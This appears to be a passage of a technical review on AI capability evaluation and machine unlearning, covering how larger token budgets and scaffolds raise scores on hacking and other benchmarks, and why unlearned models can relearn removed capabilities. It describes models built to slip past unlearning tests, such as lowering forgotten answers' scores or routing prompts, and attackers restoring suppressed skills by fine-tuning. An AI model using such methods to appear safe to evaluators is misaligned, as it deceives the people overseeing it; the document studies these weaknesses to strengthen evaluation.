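In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than the benchmarks usually allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows average gains in percentage points, except for the HealthBench budget gain, which is in that benchmark's own points. Where published budgets vary, "usual budget" means the highest one.

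| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
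| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference, but the models had not necessarily reached their limit, because their best submission was often much better than their first. A flat curve along one dimension of K is therefore weak evidence about the others.

These gains are measured by the best answer a model submitted, so a user who cannot recognise it would gain less. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the program told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. So how much an attacker gains from extra attempts depends on whether she can check the results. Checking is often possible in hacking, where an attack visibly works or fails, but it may be slow and expensive in biology. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems and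 varied widely between models.

Scaffolds also affect scores, much more for some models than for others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

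The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure. This is a problem for anyone choosing a scaffold, but it matters less for a claim about what the model can do, because tools and scaffolds are both part of the context.

It can also be hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better scaffold or a larger token budget. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold raised an agent's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, with the model and reasoning effort setting held fixed. One change was to have the agent stop and report any difficulty before continuing. But the higher-scoring scaffolds also used more tokens. The extra tokens may be partly a result of success rather than its cause, because an agent that gets further has more to do.

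Larger budgets have an especially clear effect on hacking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on simulated multi-step attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the operator. At the fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since completed the whole attack.

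On another set of hacking tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability when capped at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot make an estimate, so the capped figures are not an upper limit on what the models could do with more tokens.

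## Why can two models that answer alike differ after fine-tuning?

If two models answer every prompt with the same probabilities, no program that only calls them can tell them apart. But fine-tuning uses a model's weights to calculate how to change each one, so two models that compute the same function with different weights can receive different changes and compute different functions afterwards.

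### One gradient step

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. If a = 0, the output is 0 for every x, whatever b is. A network with b = 10 and a network with b = 0.1 then give the same output for every input.

We now train both models to output 1 when x = 1, using half the squared error, ½(f(1) − 1)², as the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to how steeply the loss changes with that weight. A small increase in a raises the output by b times as much, while changing b has no effect on the output as long as a is 0. After one step with a step size of 0.001, a becomes 0.001 × b and b does not change.

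| | b = 10 | b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at x = 1 before training | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a after one step | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Output at x = 1 after one step | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Steps until the output reaches 0.9 | 22 | about 4,100 |

The output after one step is 0.001 × b², so a hundredfold difference in b produces a 10,000-fold difference in output. The gap narrows with further training because both weights of the b = 0.1 network grow.

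The large b could be left over from earlier training. Suppose the capability is computing f(x) = x, and a network with a = 0.1 and b = 10 has it. A developer then trains the network to output 0 at x = 1. The weight a shrinks towards 0, but b only falls from 10 to 9.9995, because b's gradient is tiny when a is small. The result is the b = 10 network in the table.

The size of b may reflect how quickly the network learns in general rather than a memory, since the b = 10 network would learn to output −1 just as fast as 1. An attacker could also make up for a small b with a larger step size. With a step size of 10, the b = 0.1 network reaches an output of 0.1 in one step. But in a network with two inputs, the weights can record which input used to matter. Suppose the network computes a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with a = 0, b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 0.1. For any given step size, one step on a task that uses x₁ then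 produces 10,000 times as much output as one step on a task that uses x₂.

The numbers also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a very common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Its first step would move *a* by 0.001 in both one-input networks, giving outputs of 0.01 and 0.0001.

### The tangent kernel

The same calculation works for a network of any size. Let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the output at x changes as that weight increases. A gradient step of size η on a training input x′ with target y changes the weights by η(y − f(x′))∇f(x′). If the step is small, we can find the effect on the output at any input x by multiplying each weight's change by the corresponding number in ∇f(x) and adding up:

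> change in f(x) ≈ η × (y − f(x′)) × T(x, x′), where T(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

T is the *tangent kernel*. Two networks that compute the same function make the same error, y − f(x′), so any difference in the effect of a small first training step comes from T. For f(x) = abx, the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′. At x = x′ = 1 with a = 0, the kernel is 100 for one network and 0.01 for the other. A language model outputs many scores instead of one number, so its kernel has many entries for each pair of prompts, but the argument is the same.

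When x and x′ differ, T measures how much training on one input changes the answer to another. Two small networks that both compute |x| show how much this can vary. The first computes k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), where the slope k = 1 is shared by both sides. The second has a separate slope for each side, both equal to 1. After a training step of size 0.1 at x = 1 towards a target of 0.25, both networks output 0.925 at x = 1. At x = −1, the first network also outputs 0.925, while the second still outputs 1.

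Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this in larger networks. They built networks by hand that compute |x| through one shared mechanism, and trained others of the same size to fit it from examples. They then fine-tuned both kinds on positive inputs only, gradually lowering the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, twenty times. On negative inputs, the hand-built networks stayed much closer to |x| than the trained ones did. They had no such advantage when the fine-tuning target was a sawtooth, which lacks the symmetry of |x|.

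Lehman and Stanley found the same pattern with pictures. They compared networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same images. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) had argued that networks trained by gradient descent often have several separate mechanisms where one would be enough. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained the networks on only part of a skull, to open and close its mouth. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the other networks gradually corrupted it.

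Even two networks that start with the same function and kernel can learn at very different speeds, because the kernel changes during training. If we freeze b at 0.1 and train only a, the function and the kernel start out the same as in the unfrozen b = 0.1 network. But the frozen network needs about 230,000 steps to reach 0.9, compared with 4,100 for the unfrozen one, because its b can't grow.

### Matching a model that never learned

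Lee and colleagues tested whether real training leaves such a residue. In their arithmetic experiment, an imitator relearned multiplication and division faster than the oracle it had copied. They ran a similar experiment on language. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on an equal mix of English and Korean text. They also trained a network with random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way.

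They measured agreement by *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the oracle's probability for each token to the imitator's, weighted by the oracle's probability. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.62 and the imitator with probability 0.60, and both otherwise answer "no", the divergence is about 0.0008. The divergence fell to nearly zero for both imitators.

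Lee and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about eight million tokens. The imitator that started with the bilingual model's weights learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the imitator with fresh weights learned at nearly the oracle's pace. The ordering was the same for the arithmetic models, which had 300 million weights and relearned on about two million tokens. Lee and colleagues repeated every run at ten learning rates (step sizes) between 0.000001 and 0.001, and the old weights gave a head start at all of them, so a badly chosen learning rate for the other two models cannot explain the gap.

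As with arithmetic, the agreement covered only the kinds of text used for imitation, so the experiment does not show that two models with exactly the same function relearned at different speeds. The imitator with fresh weights also matched the oracle only approximately, yet it did not relearn quickly, so imperfect matching alone does not cause fast relearning. But the two imitators may have differed from the oracle on different prompts.

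The result shows that a model can keep a head start even when its outputs nearly match the oracle's on both the retained and the forgotten material, which rules out a natural standard for unlearning. The two-weight network makes it doubtful that even a perfect match would be enough. It is less clear how far the result extends to narrower capabilities. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training, so training pushed the weights unusually strongly to support it, whereas a dangerous specialty might make up a tiny fraction of a large model's data.

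In a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee suggests that training produces structure that supports many behaviours at once, rather than storing capabilities in separate parts that a developer could cut out. On this view, fine-tuning restores a suppressed behaviour most easily by reconnecting it to that structure. Lee writes that experiments consistently support this assumption about fine-tuning, but admits to having no formal argument that it must be true. Lee also suspects that no removal method that takes little compute will withstand a determined attacker.

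### Copying the outputs into fresh weights

Since the fresh imitator had no head start, Lee and colleagues asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could replace the oracle as the teacher. This would be useful because a developer who has trained an oracle already has a model without the capability.

The two-weight example suggests why it might work. Suppose a new network (the student) starts with a = 0.05 and b = 0.1 and is trained to imitate the b = 10 network (the teacher), which always outputs 0. The student's a shrinks to 0 and its b ends at about 0.087. The teacher's b doesn't affect this value, because the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

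Lee and colleagues first used three methods to make models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. The first method reversed training on the unwanted material, the second pushed the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens, and the third scrambled its internal activations. With the second method, the loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while that on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model was doing little better than guessing on Korean. In arithmetic, the same method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 per cent to about 1 per cent, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5 to 79.5 per cent.

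When fine-tuned, the unlearned models recovered the capability quickly, but new networks trained to imitate them recovered it much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material. The weakest case was arithmetic with scrambled activations, where the unlearned model being imitated still got 6.8 per cent of the problems it was meant to forget right and only 62 per cent of the others.

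These students could relearn much as the oracle learned, even though their answers differed from its answers. For example, a model that spreads its guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary whenever it is given Korean text is easy to tell apart from one that was never trained on any. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, matching the oracle's outputs was not enough to remove the head start, and most of the head start could be removed without matching them.

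This method requires a second training run, since the students took as many steps as the original models had. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that uses less compute and only partly randomises the old weights.

The method depends on starting the student from fresh weights. Lee cites research on *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher's traits pass to a student through apparently unrelated data, but only if both started from the same weights. A developer who starts the student from an earlier copy of the teacher could therefore transfer more than the teacher's visible behaviour.

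### Memory or general readiness

Fast relearning might reflect practice with the subject or the question format rather than a trace of the removed content. To separate these possibilities, Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, gave a 1.5-billion-weight model different training histories with invented facts. In one, the model learned the correct answer to a question. In another, it saw the same names and possible answers but never the link between them. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 other facts, which made it partly forget the earlier ones, before teaching it the correct answers.

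Over the first few updates, the odds of the correct answer grew about 19 per cent more in the history that had included it than in the history without the link. Learning a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the result. Zhou estimates that restoring a previously learned fact took about 18 per cent fewer updates than learning a new one, a modest saving compared with the gaps in the two-weight example.

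Forgetting was incomplete in this experiment. Before relearning began, the odds of the correct answer were still about one and a half times as high with the training history that had included it as with the one that had not. The relearning advantage remained positive after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but the adjustment may extrapolate beyond the facts Zhou observed.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a saving of similar size in speech models that were switched from one language to another, as children adopted abroad often are. When retrained on German, their first language, these models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models first trained on some other language. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters removed the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers held much of what remained from the first training on German.

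### Watching the weights return

In very small networks, researchers can see directly what unlearning leaves behind. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to determine whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses. Each clause, such as "x₆, x₁₁ and x₁₅ are all true", stood for a concept. The first-layer weights show which clauses the network detects, so the researchers could erase one clause and see what remained.

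They used three methods to erase the unwanted clause. Gradient ascent reverses training on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a student to imitate the network on data without the clause. In the table, a cosine distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular. Recovery means detecting at least 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfy the erased clause. Recovery times are medians, measured in epochs (passes through the fine-tuning data).

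| Method | Cosine distance from the original weights | Recovery when trained on the erased clause | Recovery when trained only on other clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | at most 0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, but 54% of runs failed within 60 |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, but 17% of runs failed within 60 |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 epochs | none within 60 epochs |

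Gradient ascent and the task vector hid the clause but barely changed its encoding. The large distance for distillation is weaker evidence of removal than it appears, because a student may detect the same clause with different units. The distilled networks' resistance to recovering the clause is more informative, but they also failed to recover it when trained on all the clauses together, so part of this resistance may be a general difficulty in adding anything new.

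Kodama and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning moves the weights out of a fragile state at random or undoes the erasure. For each unit and clause, they measured the *parallel fraction*, the share of the length of the weights' movement during fine-tuning that lies along the line of the erasure. For task-vector erasure, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, even when the model was fine-tuned on unrelated clauses. A random direction would average about 0.42 for a clause with four variables.

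That makes random drift an unlikely explanation, as Kodama and colleagues conclude. But the measure may overstate how precisely fine-tuning reverses the erasure. The variables in a clause play identical roles, so training may tend to raise or lower all their weights together, and any two such movements lie along nearly the same line. The fraction was also close to 1 for clauses that nobody had erased.

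### Recovery from unrelated data

Neural-network researchers have long studied how training on one task can restore another. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) argued that training a network on almost any new task should briefly improve an old task it has partly forgotten.

They treat a set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Let r be the distance from the present weights to the old ones, and d the distance from the old weights to those that suit the new task. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. So if training moves the weights in a straight line, a fraction t of the way to those that suit the new task, their squared distance from the old weights is about (1 − t)²r² + t²d², by Pythagoras's theorem. This distance always falls at first. If d is three times r, the distance is shortest at t = 0.1,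 when it is about 5 per cent less than at the start, and returns to its original value at t = 0.2.

The predicted recovery is therefore small and brief, as was the one Harvey and Stone observed. They taught a network 100 associations, disturbed them by training on five new ones, and then trained it on five more. Performance on the original 100 had improved in 63 per cent of 380 runs after one epoch, but in fewer than half after five. When they disturbed the weights with random noise instead, performance was still improved in most runs after 50 epochs.

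How the network forgot also matters. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, studied networks with a single layer of weights that learn two sets of associations, partly forget both and then relearn one. If random noise caused the forgetting, relearning one set removes some of the noise, which tends to improve the other set too. If all the weights shrank towards zero, relearning one set tends to make the other worse, because the weight change that restores the first set also changes the answers in the second in a way unrelated to the correct ones. Unlearning by gradient ascent neither adds random noise nor shrinks all the weights uniformly, so neither result predicts what will happen to an unlearned language model.

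In language models, the form of the fine-tuning text can matter more than its topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. They tested whether fine-tuning would let the model give those ten authors' full names again. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about those ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for the full names of authors the model had not unlearned.

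Training on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names more effectively than training on questions about the forgotten authors, under all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the name questions restored some names, while many updates on questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though those questions contained the missing names.

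The tangent kernel offers an explanation. A weight change that makes the model answer one question may also make it answer another of the same form about a different person. Yoon and colleagues report that the gradients for questions of the same form pointed in similar directions. They propose paraphrasing the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so that suppression does not depend on one wording.

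This kind of recovery is in one respect stronger evidence of residue than fast relearning. A model that had never read about an invented author could not work out the author's exact name from questions about other people, so the name must have come from the weights. The result also means that developers cannot protect an unlearned model just by keeping the forgotten material out of later fine-tuning data. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, Yoon and colleagues found that meaningless filler text brought back forgotten answers about as well as passages about the books did.

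### Same outputs, different representations

The residue can persist because a network's outputs only weakly constrain its *representations*, the patterns of activation inside it. The clearest case in *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) is a network that multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another. If we apply any invertible transformation after the first matrix and its inverse before the second, the two cancel and the function stays the same. Changing b from 10 to 0.1 while a is 0 is the simplest example. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing what the network computed.

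A difference in representation does not always affect learning. If two networks' hidden activations differ only by a rotation, their lengths and angles are the same. The tangent kernel is then the same too, and ordinary gradient descent takes both networks through the same sequence of functions. Stretching the activations, by contrast, changes the kernel. Finding different activations in an unlearned model and a retrained one is therefore not enough to show that they learn differently.

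Models whose outputs nearly match can differ internally, just as models whose outputs match exactly can. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation brings their representations close together. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) makes a similar point about unlearning, that a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten data while information about that data remains recoverable from its representations.

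*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether long shared training removes such differences. Pairs of networks started from the same weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. One network learned 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, the other did the reverse, and then both trained on the same sequence of all ten digits. After 50,000 shared updates, their accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but their representations had not converged. The networks still disagreed on about 3 per cent of images, so they did not compute quite the same function.

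Mutlu also froze networks after 10,000 shared updates and trained a new classifier on the activations of each. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the networks' early history had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy. With 50 per digit, classifiers built on networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were more accurate by 0.58 points on average.

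## Is a model that never learned the capability the right standard?

Two models that give the same answers can still learn at different speeds, so testing a claim of *no head start* requires comparing more than answers. One option is to compare weights. Requiring identical weights would be too strict, because training twice on the same data, with different starting weights and the examples in a different order, produces two different networks. Unlearning researchers instead compare how likely two procedures are to produce any given set of weights.

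### A definition based on distributions

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must now remove the influence of some of its training data, the *forget set*. The rest is the *retained data*. Let M be the weights after unlearning, and let R be the weights after retraining from scratch on the retained data alone. Both are random, and unlearning is *exact* if they have the same distribution.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two numbers describe. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible weights,

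> Pr(M is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R is in S) + δ,

and the same holds with M and R exchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues take this definition from work by Neel and colleagues in 2021. It adapts an idea from *differential privacy*, a framework for limiting how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. An ε of 0.1 lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 1.1, and δ allows a small further difference, which matters mainly for rare outcomes.

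### Why fine-tuning cannot undo the guarantee

Let f be any procedure that starts from a model's weights and produces a result, such as a test score after 500 steps of fine-tuning. Suppose first that f involves no chance. Choose a set T of results, for instance all scores above 60 per cent, and let S contain all the weights that f turns into a result in T. Then f(M) is in T exactly when M is in S, so

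> Pr(f(M) is in T) = Pr(M is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R is in S) + δ = e^ε × Pr(f(R) is in T) + δ.

If f does involve chance, for instance in the order of the fine-tuning examples, we can fix the random draws in advance. The inequality holds for every possible set of draws, so it also holds on average. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states the property for any processing, random or not.

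The definition covers every context because the procedure f can be a prompt, a scaffold, a fine-tuning recipe or all of these in succession. If 2 per cent of retrained models pass a dangerous test after some fine-tuning, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 at most about 2.3 per cent of unlearned models will pass it. With ε = 3 the limit is about 40 per cent, and with ε = 5 there is no limit. This limit does not rise with the number of calls a program makes, unlike the limit for two models that give similar answers.

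The definition also covers programs that read weights, such as the context that prints a stored answer only when it recognises M. If an attacker writes that context before the weights exist, it will recognise R almost as often as M. If she writes it after studying the weights, the studying and writing are part of f, and she would have done much the same if given R instead. The class K can therefore contain every procedure an attacker might use, including those she designs after downloading the model.

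### One model, one procedure and one attacker

A guarantee about distributions is weaker when applied to the single model that a developer releases. Consider a procedure that retrains from scratch 99 times out of 100 and otherwise returns the original model unchanged. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, even though one model in a hundred keeps the full capability. A developer therefore needs δ to be far smaller than any risk she cares about.

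Closeness in distribution also doesn't guarantee that any two particular models agree. Hsu and colleagues slightly altered images that a classifier was supposed to have forgotten. For more than 7 per cent of the forgotten images in one dataset, the unlearned model was more likely than a retrained one to recognise the altered versions, which they call residual knowledge. Two independently retrained models would presumably disagree on some altered images too, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that anything remains.

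The definition concerns a procedure, so testing it means running the procedure many times. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) did this with small networks in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In each run, they randomly chose half of a pool of training batches, trained a model on these and the retained data, and then used the unlearning algorithm to remove the chosen batches. From the unlearned model, they guessed which of the pool's batches it had been trained on. If unlearning works, these guesses are no better than chance, and the more accurate they are, the larger ε must be.

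The audit of an image classifier put ε at about 80 or more for two common methods, gradient ascent on the forget set and fine-tuning on the retained data. A guarantee that weak excludes practically nothing, since e⁸⁰ has 35 digits. A third method came with a proof, but the proof assumes a *convex* loss, which has no separate valleys where training could end up. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and the audit put this method's ε above 142.

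Low audit results are harder to interpret. For one method whose proof covers neural networks, the audit found an ε of about zero, even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues loosened the guaranteed ε to 100,000. This may mean the method removes more than its proof guarantees, or that the auditor guessed too poorly to detect what was left. Most methods with a proof require convexity. The few that don't require it add random noise to the weights to hide the difference between M and R.

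The definition also assumes that someone knows how the model was trained, since R is the output of a particular training procedure on particular data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers who start from a large pretrained language model often do not control or know its training set. The examples they try to make the model forget may never have been in that set.

Finally, the proof requires that the attacker's other knowledge be independent of how the developer obtained the weights. A copy of the original model breaks this condition, because the developer computed M from it. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that someone with both the original model and an exactly retrained one can recover more of the removed data than they could from the original alone. This is a serious problem for privacy, but it matters less for a dangerous capability,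 because an attacker who has the original already has the capability.

### Matching predictions instead

Evaluators of language models rarely have distributions of weights to compare, so they often compare predictions. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as retrain equivalent if the average squared difference between their predictions on a set of test inputs is below some tolerance. This definition lacks the property just proved, since one of Lee and colleagues' imitators nearly matched the oracle's predictions but relearned the removed material much faster.

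A large class of methods can't meet even this weaker standard. Going through the retained data again takes a lot of compute, so many methods for language models use only gradients computed on the forget set. Yu and colleagues call these methods *local*. They prove that no local method can work for every model if developers train in stages, as they usually do, because the result depends on the order of the stages.

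We can see why in a model with a single weight. Suppose each stage of training moves the weight halfway towards a target. Stage A has target 1, stage B has target 3, and the weight starts at 0. The developer then wants to remove stage A by gradient ascent, which increases the weight's distance from 1 by a tenth at every step.

| | A, then B | B, then A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight after training | 1.75 | 1.25 |
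| Weight after 7 steps of unlearning | 2.46 | 1.49 |
| Weight after training on B alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |

After seven steps, one model is almost exactly at the retrained value. The other starts on the wrong side of that value and moves further away with every step. Both models were trained on the same data, and a method that uses only the current weight and the forget set cannot distinguish their training histories. The gap between the two weights also grows by a tenth at every step.

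Yu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. After enough steps of gradient ascent, the gap between the predictions of two models with different histories grows exponentially. Once the gap is large, at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained model.

Nobody runs gradient ascent for long in practice, because it eventually ruins the model, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the problem appears early enough to matter. Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last in different versions, and the other three stages kept their order, so all four versions would have the same retrained model as their target.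 They then unlearned the refusals with three local methods.

The versions diverged within a few steps. Gradient ascent lowered Llama 8B's average log probability of refusing by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. For the two largest models, the effect on accuracy in school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of learning.

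The training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of the same unsafe answer and unlearned one. The other phrasing also became unlikely in two of the six training orders they tried. An evaluator who tested only the unlearned phrasing would have passed all six models.

These experiments compare the versions with one another and include no retrained model, so they don't show how far any version was from that target. They concern refusals rather than dangerous knowledge. The impossibility result applies only to local methods, not to those that use the retained data or prepare for unlearning during training.

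### What the trained model has thrown away

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) drops the restriction to gradients. It lets the unlearning procedure perform any computation, provided its only inputs are the trained model and the forget set.

One of their examples is a learner that looks for a cut-off on a line and returns the smallest number labelled positive. If the positive numbers are 5, 8 and 20, it returns 5. If they are 5, 90 and 95, it also returns 5. Retraining without the 5 would give 8 in the first case and 90 in the second, but in both cases the unlearning procedure receives only a model consisting of the number 5 and a request to forget it. It must treat the two cases alike, so it is wrong in at least one of them. It fails because the model did not keep the information that deletion requires, not because of training order.

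An unlearning procedure could trivially make unlearned and retrained models indistinguishable by always returning the same fixed model, but that model would be useless. Radić and colleagues therefore also require that a request to delete nothing leave the model almost unchanged.

They then calculate how much information about the data a model has to store. Suppose the learner sees 1,000 examples drawn from 1,024,000 possible positions. In the case they construct, the cut-off carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A model that supports exact deletion of up to 20 examples would have to store at least 200 bits.

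Radić and colleagues do not show that forget-only unlearning is impossible for every learner. A model that stored its whole training set could delete any part of it perfectly, and large networks do memorise a good deal, but it is an open question whether an unlearning procedure can access those memories in a useful form. The missing information concerns the retained data, so a developer who still has that data can supply it with extra work, while someone who has only downloaded the weights cannot.

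### Testing against models that never learned the facts

When models are small, researchers can build the reference model and check how well the usual tests agree with it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did this with nine open models of up to 1.7 billion weights, each with five random seeds, for a total of 45 cells. In each cell, they taught a model eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep. They made the reference by repeating the training without the four facts to be forgotten. They then applied several unlearning methods in various settings, which produced 820 unlearned models.

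A common test checks whether an unlearned model's answers match the reference on the phrasings the developer used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung took models that passed and asked them, in new words, about the facts they were meant to forget. On average, the loss on the correct answers was 2.82 nats (units of log probability) lower than for facts the models had never learned, which corresponds to a correct answer about 17 times more likely. The models had learned to suppress the facts under familiar phrasings but still retained them under others.

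When Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference model in independent runs, the runs gave somewhat different answers because low-precision arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly reproducible. For nine facts in ten, the difference between runs was at most about 0.93 nats in a typical model family, a factor of 2.5 in probability. This figure ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across families and is based on only three runs in each. A test cannot sensibly require an unlearned model to be closer to a retrained model than retrained models are to each other. The gap of 2.82 nats is three times the typical figure, so retraining noise probably doesn't explain it.

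Yang and Yeung also ran the reference through their own tests, which few evaluators do. The first version of the tests set fixed limits on how much an unlearned model could lose of the facts it was meant to keep. The reference passed every part in only one of the 45 cells. Even the model that had just learned all eight facts met the limit on retained facts in only four cells. The limits were wrong, and without the reference they might have concluded that every unlearning method fails. After they reset the limits to match the reference and its noise, 38 of the 820 models passed, 29 of them from the family whose retrained versions varied most.

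One part of the tests held up better. It is a screen that compares a model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar invented facts it was never taught. Yang and Yeung tried it on models whose true state they knew. In one model, they only subtracted 10 from the score of every token in the forgotten answers. In another, a router sent prompts that named a forgotten subject to the original base model and all other prompts to the model that knew the facts.

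| Model tested | Does it still hold the facts? | Accepted by the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model that learned all eight facts | yes | 0 of 45 cells |
| Reference, never taught the four facts | no | 44 |
| Scores of the forgotten answers lowered by 10 | yes | 28 |
| Router in front of the model | yes | 10 |

The full set of tests that run the model without further training detected most of the models with lowered scores. In 12 of the 45 cells, one of these models passed every test, because lowering the scores by a fixed amount happened to leave the forgotten answers about as unlikely as they were for the reference model. Yang and Yeung conclude that such tests can assess models from ordinary unlearning methods but not those from a developer who is trying to pass. To detect a model designed to pass, an evaluator would have to train it further or examine its internals.

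### Removing examples or removing an ability

So far the reference has been a model retrained without the forget set, but that may be the wrong reference for a dangerous capability. Suppose 50,000 of a model's training documents are about virology and a developer lists 1,000 of them as the forget set. Exact unlearning produces a model trained on the other 49,000, which will still be able to answer a great many virology questions.

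Triantafillou and colleagues propose two words for the two aims. *Untraining* removes the influence of the listed examples, and its reference is a model trained without them. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes a whole behaviour or concept of which the listed examples are only a sample. Its reference is a model trained without any example of that behaviour, listed or not. The usual (ε, δ) definition describes untraining.

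Untraining an example and unlearning the behaviour it illustrates can require very different changes to a model. If a developer trained the model with differential privacy, no single example had much influence on it, so untraining one requires almost no change, while unlearning the behaviour may require a large one. Tests for untraining can therefore mislead when used to check whether a capability is gone. Privacy researchers often test whether an attacker can tell that a particular document was in the training data. A model may pass this test for all 1,000 virology papers and still explain their contents, because it learned the same things from other papers.

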